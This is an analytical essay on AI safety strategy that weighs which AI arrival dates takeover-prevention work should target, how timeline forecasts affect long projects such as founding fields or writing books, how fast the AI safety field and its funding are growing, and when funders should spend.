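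The totals for 2027 and 2045 are nearly the same, though, so the top row can't explain much of the difference between them. The larger changes are in the rows about values and reflection. Between 2035 and 2045, Taylor's biggest change is in reflection, which falls from 55% to 40%, and MacAskill's is in values, which fall from 19.5% to 13.7%. Power matters in these rows too, because a world run by a hundred people passes the twenty-person test but may have few leaders with good values.

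These rows also have the least evidence behind them. Taylor calls her figures for both "illegible guesses". In Forethought's note, MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection, partly because of a counterargument he credits to Taylor. If AI-made ideologies became extremely persuasive, state control of information might protect people from them, which would favour a world led by China. Changing a single guess can also change how the dates rank. If Taylor had kept reflection at 55% in 2045, her 2045 future would have come out slightly better than her 2027 one.

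The values row also depends on the reader's ethics. MacAskill puts some weight on the view that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism would qualify. A reader content with a world that avoids both a tiny ruling clique and a major catastrophe can ignore the last two rows. The 2035 future is then only 4–6% better than the 2027 one and 8–10% better than the 2045 one. For that reader, K barely depends on the date, and the best date for takeover work is the one when they can remove the most risk.

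Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that the estimate is fragile, and that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily rank the earliest date highest. They first expected later dates to give a better future, because the early scenarios seemed so chaotic, and changed their minds largely after thinking harder about China. They think the useful result is the conceptual point that K has to be counted at all, and I don't think the numbers can support much more than that.

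### Which date suits which kind of work

Takeover impact depends on both K and how much risk a given effort can remove. Forethought's note discusses the second factor but doesn't estimate it. If AI comes early, the risk is probably higher and fewer people are working on it, so there is more left to do. If AI comes late, governments and philanthropists will have had years to notice the problem and may deal with much of it anyway.

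Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly clear the 30–50% threshold, and should focus on the early end of a range from two to ten years away. For funders, they favour dates closer to 2035, because in a short timeline skilled people would be scarce and a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well. A slower takeoff might also give funders a long period in which they could pay for almost any number of human-level AI researchers.

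For people trying to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where AI arrives more than ten years from now, such as in 2045. The chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher by then, so improvements are less likely to be wasted. They can't tell whether improvements will also be easier to make by then. Researchers have studied threats such as AI-enabled coups in depth only in the last few years, and another decade or two might produce much better ideas. But many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would probably have less influence if a government or Chinese project built the AI instead.

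The argument from P is weak for anyone who thinks takeover is unlikely. If the risk falls from 20% in an early scenario to 10% in a late one, P rises from 80% to 90%, and the same improvement in K is worth only 12.5% more in the late scenario. A modest loss of influence would cancel that gain. If the risk falls from 50% to 16%, the improvement is worth 68% more, and it would take a larger loss of influence to cancel the gain.

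### Where the danger is, and where effort can reduce it

Oscar Delaney, who commented on drafts of Forethought's note, collects further considerations on both sides in *What timelines to act on*. He calls one argument for prioritizing short timelines "firefighting". People who think AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely often expect most of the danger to come if AI arrives unusually early. The typical catastrophe might then happen at, say, the 20th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they give AI a 20% chance of having arrived.

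As of November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–2059 and 15% in the rest of the century. These are opinions more than tested forecasts, because the question resolves in 2125 and nobody could be scored after an existential catastrophe.

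An imaginary forecaster with a multi-decade timeline gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2030, 20% in the 2030s, 40% in 2040–2059 and 35% later this century. Multiplying each chance by the Metaculus risk for that period gives 2.5, 5.6, 6.4 and about 5.3 percentage points of danger. If the chance of AGI and the danger are both spread evenly within each period, half the danger comes before about mid-2045, the 36th percentile of the forecast, although the forecaster's median for AGI is 2052. Firefighting points to earlier dates, but less strongly than in Delaney's example.

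Danger is only worth targeting if effort can reduce it, which can be a reason to focus on late AI. This consideration is called "playing to your outs". A card player who is losing badly plays as if the few cards that could still save the hand are coming. Similarly, someone who thinks early AI means almost certain catastrophe might work on scenarios where AI comes late and there is still a chance of success. Delaney refers here to a model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. In this model, extra effort achieves most when success and failure are equally likely, and very little when either is nearly certain. If the risk is r, a small extra effort reduces it in proportion to r × (1 − r).

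The same curve can therefore support either side. Suppose the risk is r₁ if AI comes early and a lower r₂ if it comes late. The effort achieves more in the early case whenever the two risks add up to less than 100%, because the difference is proportional to (r₁ − r₂) × (1 − r₁ − r₂). The Metaculus figures of 50% and 16% favour the early date. For a pessimist who puts the risks at 95% and 60%, the same effort removes about five times as much risk in the late case.

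Combining the curve with Forethought's estimate of K also gives a rough check on the threshold for direct work. The table uses the Metaculus figures as takeover risks and assumes the same small effort at each date.

| Arrival | Metaculus risk | r × (1 − r) | Takeover impact with Taylor's K (2035 = 100) | Takeover impact with MacAskill's K (2035 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 0.25 | 95 | 79 |
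| 2035 | 28% | 0.20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2045 | 16% | 0.13 | 38 | 41 |

Effort aimed at the 2027 scenario removes about 24% more risk than effort aimed at 2035, but to put 2027 ahead, neglectedness would have to add another 5% on Taylor's figures or 26% on MacAskill's. The 2045 scenario is well behind, because there is less risk to remove and because Taylor and MacAskill think the future at stake is worth less.

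### Neglect and predictability

Neglectedness could easily make that much difference. If one more person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field, it will halve if the field doubles in size by 2035. Delaney adds that most of the world isn't taking a near-term surge in AI capability seriously, so people who take it seriously have unusual influence. The effect is limited because colleagues also help each other, and a policy proposal gets further when officials already care about the problem.

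Time has also weakened the case for 2027 in particular. When Taylor and MacAskill wrote in January 2026, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, and it is now about one. Even neglected work has to finish in time to be useful. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that under the shortest credible timelines many research investments and institutional preparations would not mature soon enough.

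Predictability is another reason to favour work that assumes AI will come soon. If it does, people already have a good idea of which companies will build it, how they will train it and which politicians will be in charge. Researchers preparing for AI in the 2040s have to guess at all of this. Levin points out that their work achieves less both because more people will be working on the problem by then and because the guesses may be wrong. A general qualification, such as a master's degree, stays useful across a wider range of futures.

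Early AI may still be less predictable than it looks. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who do well on short, clearly specified questions may do badly at predicting when AGI will arrive, and that nobody can test this because AGI will arrive only once. They cite an analysis of 95 past AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions. Even over a few months, the AI Futures Project's model did not predict the acceleration that METR later estimated at Anthropic. But someone planning for an early arrival mostly needs to know who will build the AI and how, which is easier to predict than the date.

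### Careers and politics

Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later, which Delaney counts in favour of long timelines. Levin's main example shows how much this argument depends on the weights used. He imagines someone choosing between an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036. On Greenblatt's weights, starting work immediately scores 60 (15 + 25 + 20) and the degree scores 63 (1.4 × (25 + 20)). Levin's adjustment for leverage raises the score for starting immediately to 87 and lowers the degree's to about 60.

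For a student with a multi-decade timeline, it is more useful to compare 2035 with 2045. On the figures in the table above, the student would have to be about two and a half times as effective in 2045 as in 2035 for work on AI takeover risk aimed at 2045 to do as much good. Some careers grow that fast, particularly in politics, but often most of the growth comes in the first ten years. Career growth is therefore a strong reason for a student not to plan around 2027, but it is a weaker reason to plan around 2045.

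Delaney's political consideration is narrower still. People who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety regulation may prefer to plan for a later government. That administration leaves office in January 2029, so the consideration matters when deciding whether to plan for AI arriving in 2027, but not when choosing between 2035 and 2045. It has also looked weaker since the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, though officials who will restrict a model may still refuse to pass a safety law.

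Delaney also points out that people can switch from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones more easily than the reverse, which favours starting with short-timeline plans. But Delaney adds that some work has to be done in sequence over many years, so it can't wait.

### Planning around the 30th percentile

Delaney is unsure how these considerations balance. He thinks the reasons to focus on shorter timelines are a bit stronger, and suggests that the field should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of its forecast instead of the median. He chose that figure by judgement, but it is close to the 36th percentile calculated from the Metaculus risks for the imaginary forecaster. He also calls his suggestion very simplistic. Ideally, people would consider the effects of their work at every date, weighted by probability. They should also specialise, even when they share a forecast, with staff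 at leading AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

Planning for the 30th percentile instead of the median changes little for people with short timelines. Levin reports that Greenblatt's forecast gives roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031, so the planning date moves forward by only about two years. Longer forecasts are usually more spread out, so the shift is much bigger. Erdil's 2025 forecast for remote work had a median of about 2045 but gave a 30% chance within ten years, so the planning date would be around 2035. For the median expert on the LEAP panel, the 30th percentile falls in the mid-2040s, more than ten years before the 50% date.

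Multiplying the imaginary forecaster's probabilities by the takeover impact in the table also puts the 2030s first, on both Taylor's and MacAskill's figures, even though the forecaster thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2040–2059. People working to reduce takeover risk can therefore hold a multi-decade timeline and still prepare mainly for the 2030s. People working to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover have less reason to shift their focus to the earlier period, especially if they think an early arrival would probably end in takeover.

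## How much is a project worth that takes ten years to pay off?

Someone preparing for AI in the late 2030s or the 2040s can consider projects that make little sense for 2028, such as founding a research field. Projects like this have a long payoff lag, which is the time between starting a project and its having its effect, and transformative AI may arrive before they are done. The chance that it hasn't arrived by then is called the survival probability. In the simplest case,

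expected value = value if finished in time × survival probability at the payoff lag.

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord applies this to writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, counting planning, writing, the publisher's schedule and at least a year on sale. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord had assumed there was no time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

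Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for its arrival is 2038. He gives a 10% chance that it comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

### A ten-year project begun in 2027

Suppose a project starts in January 2027 and has its whole effect in January 2037. The last column of the table is one divided by the survival probability. To match the expected value of a project that takes effect immediately, this one must do that many times as much good if it finishes in time.

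| Forecast | Chance the project finishes in time | How good it must be |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert, spring 2026 | About 80% | 1.25 times as good |
| Ord, 2026 | Slightly over 50% | About twice as good |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 24% | About four times as good |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | At most 35–65%, probably much less | At least 1.5–3 times as good, probably much more |

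The LEAP figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The Kokotajlo figure comes from Ord, who breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts by US presidential term. The forecast puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next and 13% on the one after, which leaves 24% for after January 2037.

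In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that such AI will arrive before 2028, which leaves a 35–65% chance that it won't. The chance that it still won't have arrived by 2037, when the project would pay off, must be a good deal lower. But in August, according to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead still gave a 20% chance that even the Automated Coder, a much earlier milestone, would not exist by January 2035. A reasonable guess for the group's current view of 2037 might be 10–20%, in which case the project would have to be five to ten times as good as the immediate alternative.

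These forecasts are for different events, none of which is quite the deadline that matters. A book meant to influence policy has to come out while people can still change course, and alignment theory has to be ready when developers train the system that needs it. Either deadline could fall years before most of the LEAP panel agrees that AGI exists, so 80% is probably too high. The AI Futures Project's figures are too low because its forecasts leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which would give a long project more time.

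Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. His guess seems plausible under his own forecast. Under the LEAP figures, a long project would almost always remain the best option, because it only needs to be 25% better than the second best, but under the AI Futures Project's figures it would usually fall behind a faster one.

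Ord's examples of long projects are all successes, though. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord says they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Some of those people would have donated anyway, and many organisations founded with similar hopes never grow. A project with a 5% chance each year of collapsing for ordinary reasons has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. On the LEAP figures, that risk reduces the project's expected value more than the risk of AI arriving first.

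### When the forecast changes halfway

The forecast that justifies a ten-year project will probably change before the project ends. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Eli Lifland's past medians for AI that matches top experts. He gave 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Three months later he moved his median about a year and a half earlier, according to the AI Futures Project.

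On Lifland's 2021 forecast, a ten-year project due to finish in 2031 would have kept roughly 90% of its value. On his April 2025 forecast, it would have kept only about half. But the project would have been four years old by then, and if it cost the same every year, only 60% of the cost would be left to spend. Finishing it would be worthwhile if the result was at least 1.2 times as good as what the project's full cost could achieve elsewhere (0.6 ÷ 0.5). Starting the same project from scratch, with the same chance of success, would require the result to be twice as good. So a shortened forecast can be a good reason not to start long projects without being a good reason to abandon those well under way.

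### Early results and neglected work

Few projects deliver everything on the last day. A doctoral student publishes papers before graduating, and a new institute can advise a government in its second year. When the benefits are spread out, the formula applies to each part separately:

expected value = the sum, over all years, of the benefit arriving in that year × the survival probability for that year.

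Suppose half of the ten-year project's benefit arrives in January 2029 and half in January 2037. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the survival probabilities for those dates are 72% and 24%, so the project keeps 48% of its value, twice what it would keep if all the benefit arrived in 2037. On Ord's forecast, the probabilities are roughly 90% and 50%, so it keeps 70%. On the LEAP figures, it keeps at most 90%, because the second half keeps only about 80% of its value. Early results therefore matter most to people with short timelines, and a funder who doubts a ten-year proposal might do better to ask what it could deliver by the second year than to reject it.

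Ord expects transformative AI to disrupt plans that mature after it arrives, but a disrupted project may still keep some of its value. If finishing late delivered a fifth of the benefit, a project with a 50% survival probability would keep 60% of its value.

Work is worth more when a field is neglected, which mostly counts against long projects because the field will probably be larger by the time they finish. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. For example, an hour of safety research now could instead be spent training someone who will do research in 2037. If the field triples in size by then, and the value of an hour falls in proportion, each later hour does a third as much good. On Ord's forecast, there is also only about an even chance that the research comes in time. The hour of training would therefore need to produce about six hours of later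 research to break even, with growth in the field contributing a factor of three and the risk of lateness a factor of two.

This penalty depends on whether the growing field would do the same work. Growth in the field makes little difference to a line of research so unfashionable that only a handful of people would be working on it even in 2037.

### Broad preparation early, narrow work late

Ord had already considered the same problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), where he asked which kinds of work people should do first if the danger was decades away. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. That put most of the risk 25 to 35 years ahead. The LEAP panel's figures reach even odds in the later 2050s, so someone who accepts them today is in much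 the same position.

Ord's reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that the approach was wrong, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Developers did turn to a different kind of system, the transformer, which did not exist in 2014.

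Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. One is course-setting, which means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. A field that corrects a mistake in its second year wastes far less effort than one that corrects it in its twentieth. Self-improvement, such as education or a better-run organisation, also brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. Growth can bring the largest benefits, because new people recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building could lead to a hundred hours of later work. Money, political influence and committed supporters are also less exposed to nearsightedness, because people can redirect them once they understand the problem better.

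Ord saw limits to this reasoning. Recruitment slows once the easiest people to reach have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse. He also thought some specific research was worth doing early because it shows whether the risk is real, gives the subject academic credibility, or attracts supporters who would lose interest in an entirely abstract cause.

He was least certain about serial work, where each step has to follow the one before, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Adding people doesn't speed up such work much, which is a reason to start early, but he couldn't tell how early. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, and starting far ahead raises the risk of working on the wrong problem.

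### Why early scenarios still deserve extra work

In a note added to his essay, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with the point that safety work for an early arrival of AI is more neglected, which is a reason to do specific research sooner. Cotton-Barratt built this into two simple models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in twenty to seventy years ("later").

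Both models assume that nobody knows even roughly how hard the safety problem is. In that case each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it, and the value of one more unit of work is inversely proportional to all the work the problem will receive. If work today doesn't affect how much others do, the comparison is

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = (p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon).

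Here p is the probability of facing each scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work done before the solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for estimates, and their median answers give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. By these estimates, AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as late, but work on the early scenario was still about three times as valuable.

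His other model assumes that work attracts more work. Total effort grows exponentially, so adding 1% to the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher whenever the solution is needed. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the "later" problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes "later" work about one and a half times as valuable.

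Cotton-Barratt chose assumptions that err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie in between. He concluded that the two kinds of work had similar value, with a weak case for more attention to early AI. Even that conclusion depends on a few guesses that varied widely. Combining the lowest answers to each question in the direct-work model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

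The probabilities have also changed since 2015. The LEAP panel's overall figures give AGI roughly a 33% chance of arriving by the end of 2046 and a 45% chance in the following fifty years. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 0.7, up from 0.22. With the other estimates unchanged, both models would now favour preparing for AI within twenty years, even for someone who accepts the panel's mid-century dates. Those other estimates are surely out of date too, so the new ratios are only a rough indication.

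Someone who prioritises scenarios where AI arrives early can still favour a ten-year project, because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" would now run to 2046. A project begun in 2027 could finish nine years before then.

### Can long-timeline work wait?

Someone who accepts all this might still argue for doing short-timeline work now, while it can help, and long-timeline work later, if timelines turn out to be long.

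Waiting makes sense for a good deal of work. Nobody needs to draft rules in 2027 for a kind of AI that may appear in 2040. Whoever drafts them in 2037 will know much more about what to regulate, and the delay will do little harm.

Serial work is different because a larger budget can't speed it up much. Suppose a research programme needs fifteen years of consecutive steps and AI arrives in 2045. If the programme starts in 2027, it finishes in 2042, but if it starts in 2032, it finishes in 2047, after AI has arrived. A single delay may still be acceptable, because the arrival date is uncertain. On the LEAP figures, postponing a ten-year project by five years lowers its survival probability from a little over 80% to about 75%, a loss of roughly a tenth. It makes sense to spend those five years on short-timeline work first if that work would be worth more than the loss.

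But the argument will apply just as well in 2032. Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until transformative AI is nearly here, so people may never learn that they have twenty years. Someone who always sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, and always gives that case priority, will never start the long project. A plan to start it later needs a start date, or a limit on how much of the field's effort goes to short-timeline work.

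Work that compounds usually loses more from a delay. If a research field can grow by 20% a year, starting five years later leaves it with 40% as many people at any given date while the growth continues. If Ord and MacAskill had waited until 2014 to start Giving What We Can, it would now be twelve years old instead of seventeen, with a correspondingly smaller membership if it had grown along the same path. The loss is smaller if growth levels off well before AI arrives, because the late starter has time to catch up.

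One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that AI arrives in 2045 and ask whether a project started in 2035, with generous funding, could still deliver its full result in time. A book could, since it needs only about five years, but a fifteen-year chain of research could not. A new academic field would also struggle, unless it could hire experienced people from neighbouring subjects.

The answer can differ for a field and for a person. The field can train a new doctoral student in 2035, but someone who is 25 now can't so easily postpone their own education for ten years. A movement that needs an ally in government in 2045 might win over an official who is already senior by then, but anyone who hopes to be that official has to start working toward the position much sooner.

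## How fast should the AI safety field grow, and when should its money be spent?

How fast the AI safety field grows will partly determine whether long projects can find staff and funding in 2035 or 2045. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) counted about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. That is almost triple its estimate of 400 for 2022. Over the whole period since 2010, growth has been slower, at about 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the rest. At those rates, the field would have 1,400–1,500 people by the end of 2026.

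McAleese used websites to estimate how many people worked at organisations he recognised as working on AI safety. One commenter, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 on McAleese's list, and that the list left out many Chinese groups and academics who don't call their work AI safety. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. The true total is probably higher than 1,100, but the growth rates may still be about right if he missed a similar share of people each year.

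Funding has grown much faster than staff. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists amounts for eleven funders that add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expects to direct $350 million, up from $60 million, and the OpenAI Foundation expects to direct $250 million, up from nothing. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Even so, funding per person seems to have risen from about $500,000 to $1.2 million in a year. Part of the increase will pay for work in later years, since the largest grants often cover two or three years.

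### What eighteen years of growth would do

Effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied many of the field's people and donors, has grown by 10–25% a year, according to Taylor and MacAskill's note for Forethought. They think a similar pace could plausibly continue for another ten to twenty years. The table applies such rates to a field of 1,400 people from 2027 to 2045, assuming that nobody leaves and that newcomers arrive without experience.

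| Annual growth | Size in 2045 compared with 2027 | Staff in 2045 | Share who joined after 2027 | Share with at least five years' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 times | 7,800 | 82% | 62% |
| 20% | 27 times | 37,000 | 96% | 40% |
| 25% | 56 times | 78,000 | 98% | 33% |

Small annual losses have a large effect over eighteen years. If a field growing at 25% a year lost an extra 3% of its people each year, it would be 32 times its starting size in 2045 instead of 56 times. McAleese's growth rates already account for people who left, so departures would lower them only if the departure rate rose.

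Growth could cause the field's values to drift. At 25% annual growth, almost everyone in the field in 2045 would have joined after 2027, so today's priorities would survive only if newcomers adopted them. Some change would be healthy, since today's priorities may be wrong. But if people joined mainly for well-paid jobs, the field could grow to 78,000 people with little interest in the problem it was meant to solve.

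People also leave for AI companies, though a move to a company's safety team doesn't shrink the field. McAleese's technical list includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The field more clearly loses people when they move to work that makes AI more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which reports a 2024 survey of alumni of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, lists three who had finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24 and said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were in pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns its general abilities. That is a small number, but such jobs have probably become more attractive now that Anthropic's shares are making many of its employees rich.

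The shortage of experienced people may be a tighter limit. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme, which has around 100 mentors. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Fast growth makes the shortage worse. If the field grows by 10% a year, up to 62% of its people could have five years' experience, but at 25% a year no more than a third could, unless organisations hired experienced people from outside the field. Managers are easier to hire from outside than researchers are, since a good project manager doesn't need to be a great safety researcher.

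AI may also take over much of the research, letting funders pay for AI systems to do it instead of recruiting people. The number of human researchers would then matter less, and money and good judgement about what to work on would matter more. Even if full automation doesn't come until the 2040s, this could happen to safety research by 2035. The field would then have only about eight years to grow before the number of human researchers lost much of its importance. Growing at 25% a year, it would become six times as large in that time, rather than 56 times.

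### Training people for 2035 or 2045

The best route into the field depends on when the person will be needed. The table gives rough dates for people who succeed.

| Begun in 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month fellowship | Seven years' experience, perhaps leading a team | A senior figure |
| Doctorate | Finished around 2032 and starting to supervise others | Running a laboratory or department |
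| Outreach to a sixteen-year-old | Aged 24, in a first job or a doctorate | Aged 34 and able to lead a project |
| Support for a candidate for local or state office | Perhaps entering national politics | Perhaps senior enough to shape national law |
| A safety community in China | The first researchers it has trained can mentor others | Possibly an established field with access to government |

Only the fellowships have much outcome data. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 people took part over four years, about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded startups in the field. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that, of the smaller group who continued after the main programme in spring 2024, 61% were in full-time safety work within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work.

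These figures overstate the fellowship's effect. MATS accepts about one applicant in eighteen, and many people that strong would have found a job in the field anyway. In a 2025 survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. So part of its effect may be to help employers find good candidates. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

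Many fellows seem to take a year or so to publish research, even after a short fellowship. In the two latest cohorts surveyed, 33–40% of respondents had published something since the programme, compared with 64–100% in earlier cohorts, though each cohort had only 4 to 20 respondents.

A doctorate takes much longer, but it can produce the supervisors that the fellowships lack. Founding a new field takes longer still. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. McAleese found that 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed AI governance as an interest in 2022, and more than 300 did in 2025.

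Taylor and MacAskill suggest the last three routes in the table as investments for 2035 or 2045, but give no outcome data for them. Outreach to school students does much more for 2045 than for 2035, when most of them will have only just started work. Politics is riskier because most people who win a junior office never reach a powerful one. A funder would therefore have to support many candidates and expect most to drop out.

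China has the smallest base of AI safety specialists. McAleese's lists contain fewer than fifty people at Chinese organisations. Even if the true number is several times higher, growth of 25% a year would give China only several thousand specialists by 2045, when Taylor and MacAskill think it would be as likely as the US to lead in AI. The same shortage of mentors would limit growth there, and foreign money can't quickly fix that. Someone who takes the 2045 scenario seriously therefore has a good reason to start building the field in China early.

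### Cook and Corlouer's spending model

Funders can invest money now and spend it later, which makes sense only if later spending will do enough additional good. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of this money on research and some on influencing how people develop AI, and invests the rest.

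The model tracks money (M), research (R) and influence (I). With Cook's best guesses for the constants, they change each year as follows:

change in M = r × M − research spending − influence spending

change in R = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The return on capital, r, starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. The exponents on spending represent diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget yields only 1.23 times as much new research (2^0.3). Influence makes further influence easier to gain, because people who are already trusted get more chances to be heard. But c falls over time as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. Research loses 3% of its value each year as it becomes outdated. Influence loses about 25%, since the companies the field knows best may fall behind.

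Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The chance that AI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, as in the model Delaney cites. The model then looks for the spending schedule that maximises

the sum, over all years, of the chance AGI arrives in year t × the chance of success if it does × e^(−0.02t).

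The last factor reduces the weight of later years by about 2% a year, mainly because another catastrophe might make the work irrelevant. The table gives the best average annual spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital.

| Median date for AGI | Success is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

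If success is hard, a funder who expects AGI in 2030 should spend fastest of all, while one who expects it in 2050 should spend slowest. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, early spending falls on the flat beginning of the curve and achieves little, so a funder with enough time does better to let the money grow until it can pay for the steep part.

Getting the pace of spending right matters less when AGI is further away. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates that with a median AGI date of 2030 and medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39% better than spending 4% of capital every year. With a median of 2050, the gain is 12%, or less than 2% if success is hard. Planning for timelines that are too long is also a worse mistake than planning for ones that are too short. A funder who was nearly certain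 of medium timelines and then switched to short ones did 40% more good by changing the schedule, compared with 20% for a funder who switched the other way. This is a reason for a funder with a multi-decade timeline to spend somewhat faster than the timeline alone would suggest.

In November 2022, Cook tried ranges of values for nearly all the inputs instead of single guesses. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. When the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

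The model has around forty adjustable inputs, and Cook had thought about some of them for only five minutes. Its biggest acknowledged weakness is that it hardly accounts for research the funder doesn't pay for, which matters most on long timelines. If universities and governments have done most of the necessary work by 2045, the funder's schedule makes little difference. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI and that better AI doesn't speed up safety research. The 3% annual loss looks optimistic, since it leaves 43% of today's research useful after 28 years. Cook guessed that only 1–30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050.

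In a second version of the model, the funder draws on a growing stock of people, skills and trust. Oddly, the funder draws on it fastest after the year when AGI is most likely to arrive, because the stock is still growing quickly. In the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, one reader asked whether this counted against the model. The result follows from assuming that resources keep growing by at least 20% a year, a rate few movements sustain for decades.

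The assumptions about money became outdated fastest. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook attributed to effective altruist donors in October 2022, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Cook had calculated that these donors' money was growing by 21% a year. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the growth since 2015 would have been 6–7% a year, close to the rate the paper called "highly pessimistic".

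### Money that depends on AI shares

Much of the money the field now expects depends on the value of AI companies, especially Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, calculates that the charitable commitments of Anthropic and its staff were worth about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. These commitments include a fund holding 5% of the company, shares pledged by employees, and the company's matching donations. Each $10 change in the share price changes their total value by about $16 billion. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they can legally change their minds.

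Little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The fund has no timetable for making grants. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that don't have to pay out anything in any given year.

Not all of the $144 billion is meant for AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities working on global poverty and animal welfare that also hope for a share. But if a tenth of the money went to AI safety, it would equal about eight years of giving at the 2026 rate.

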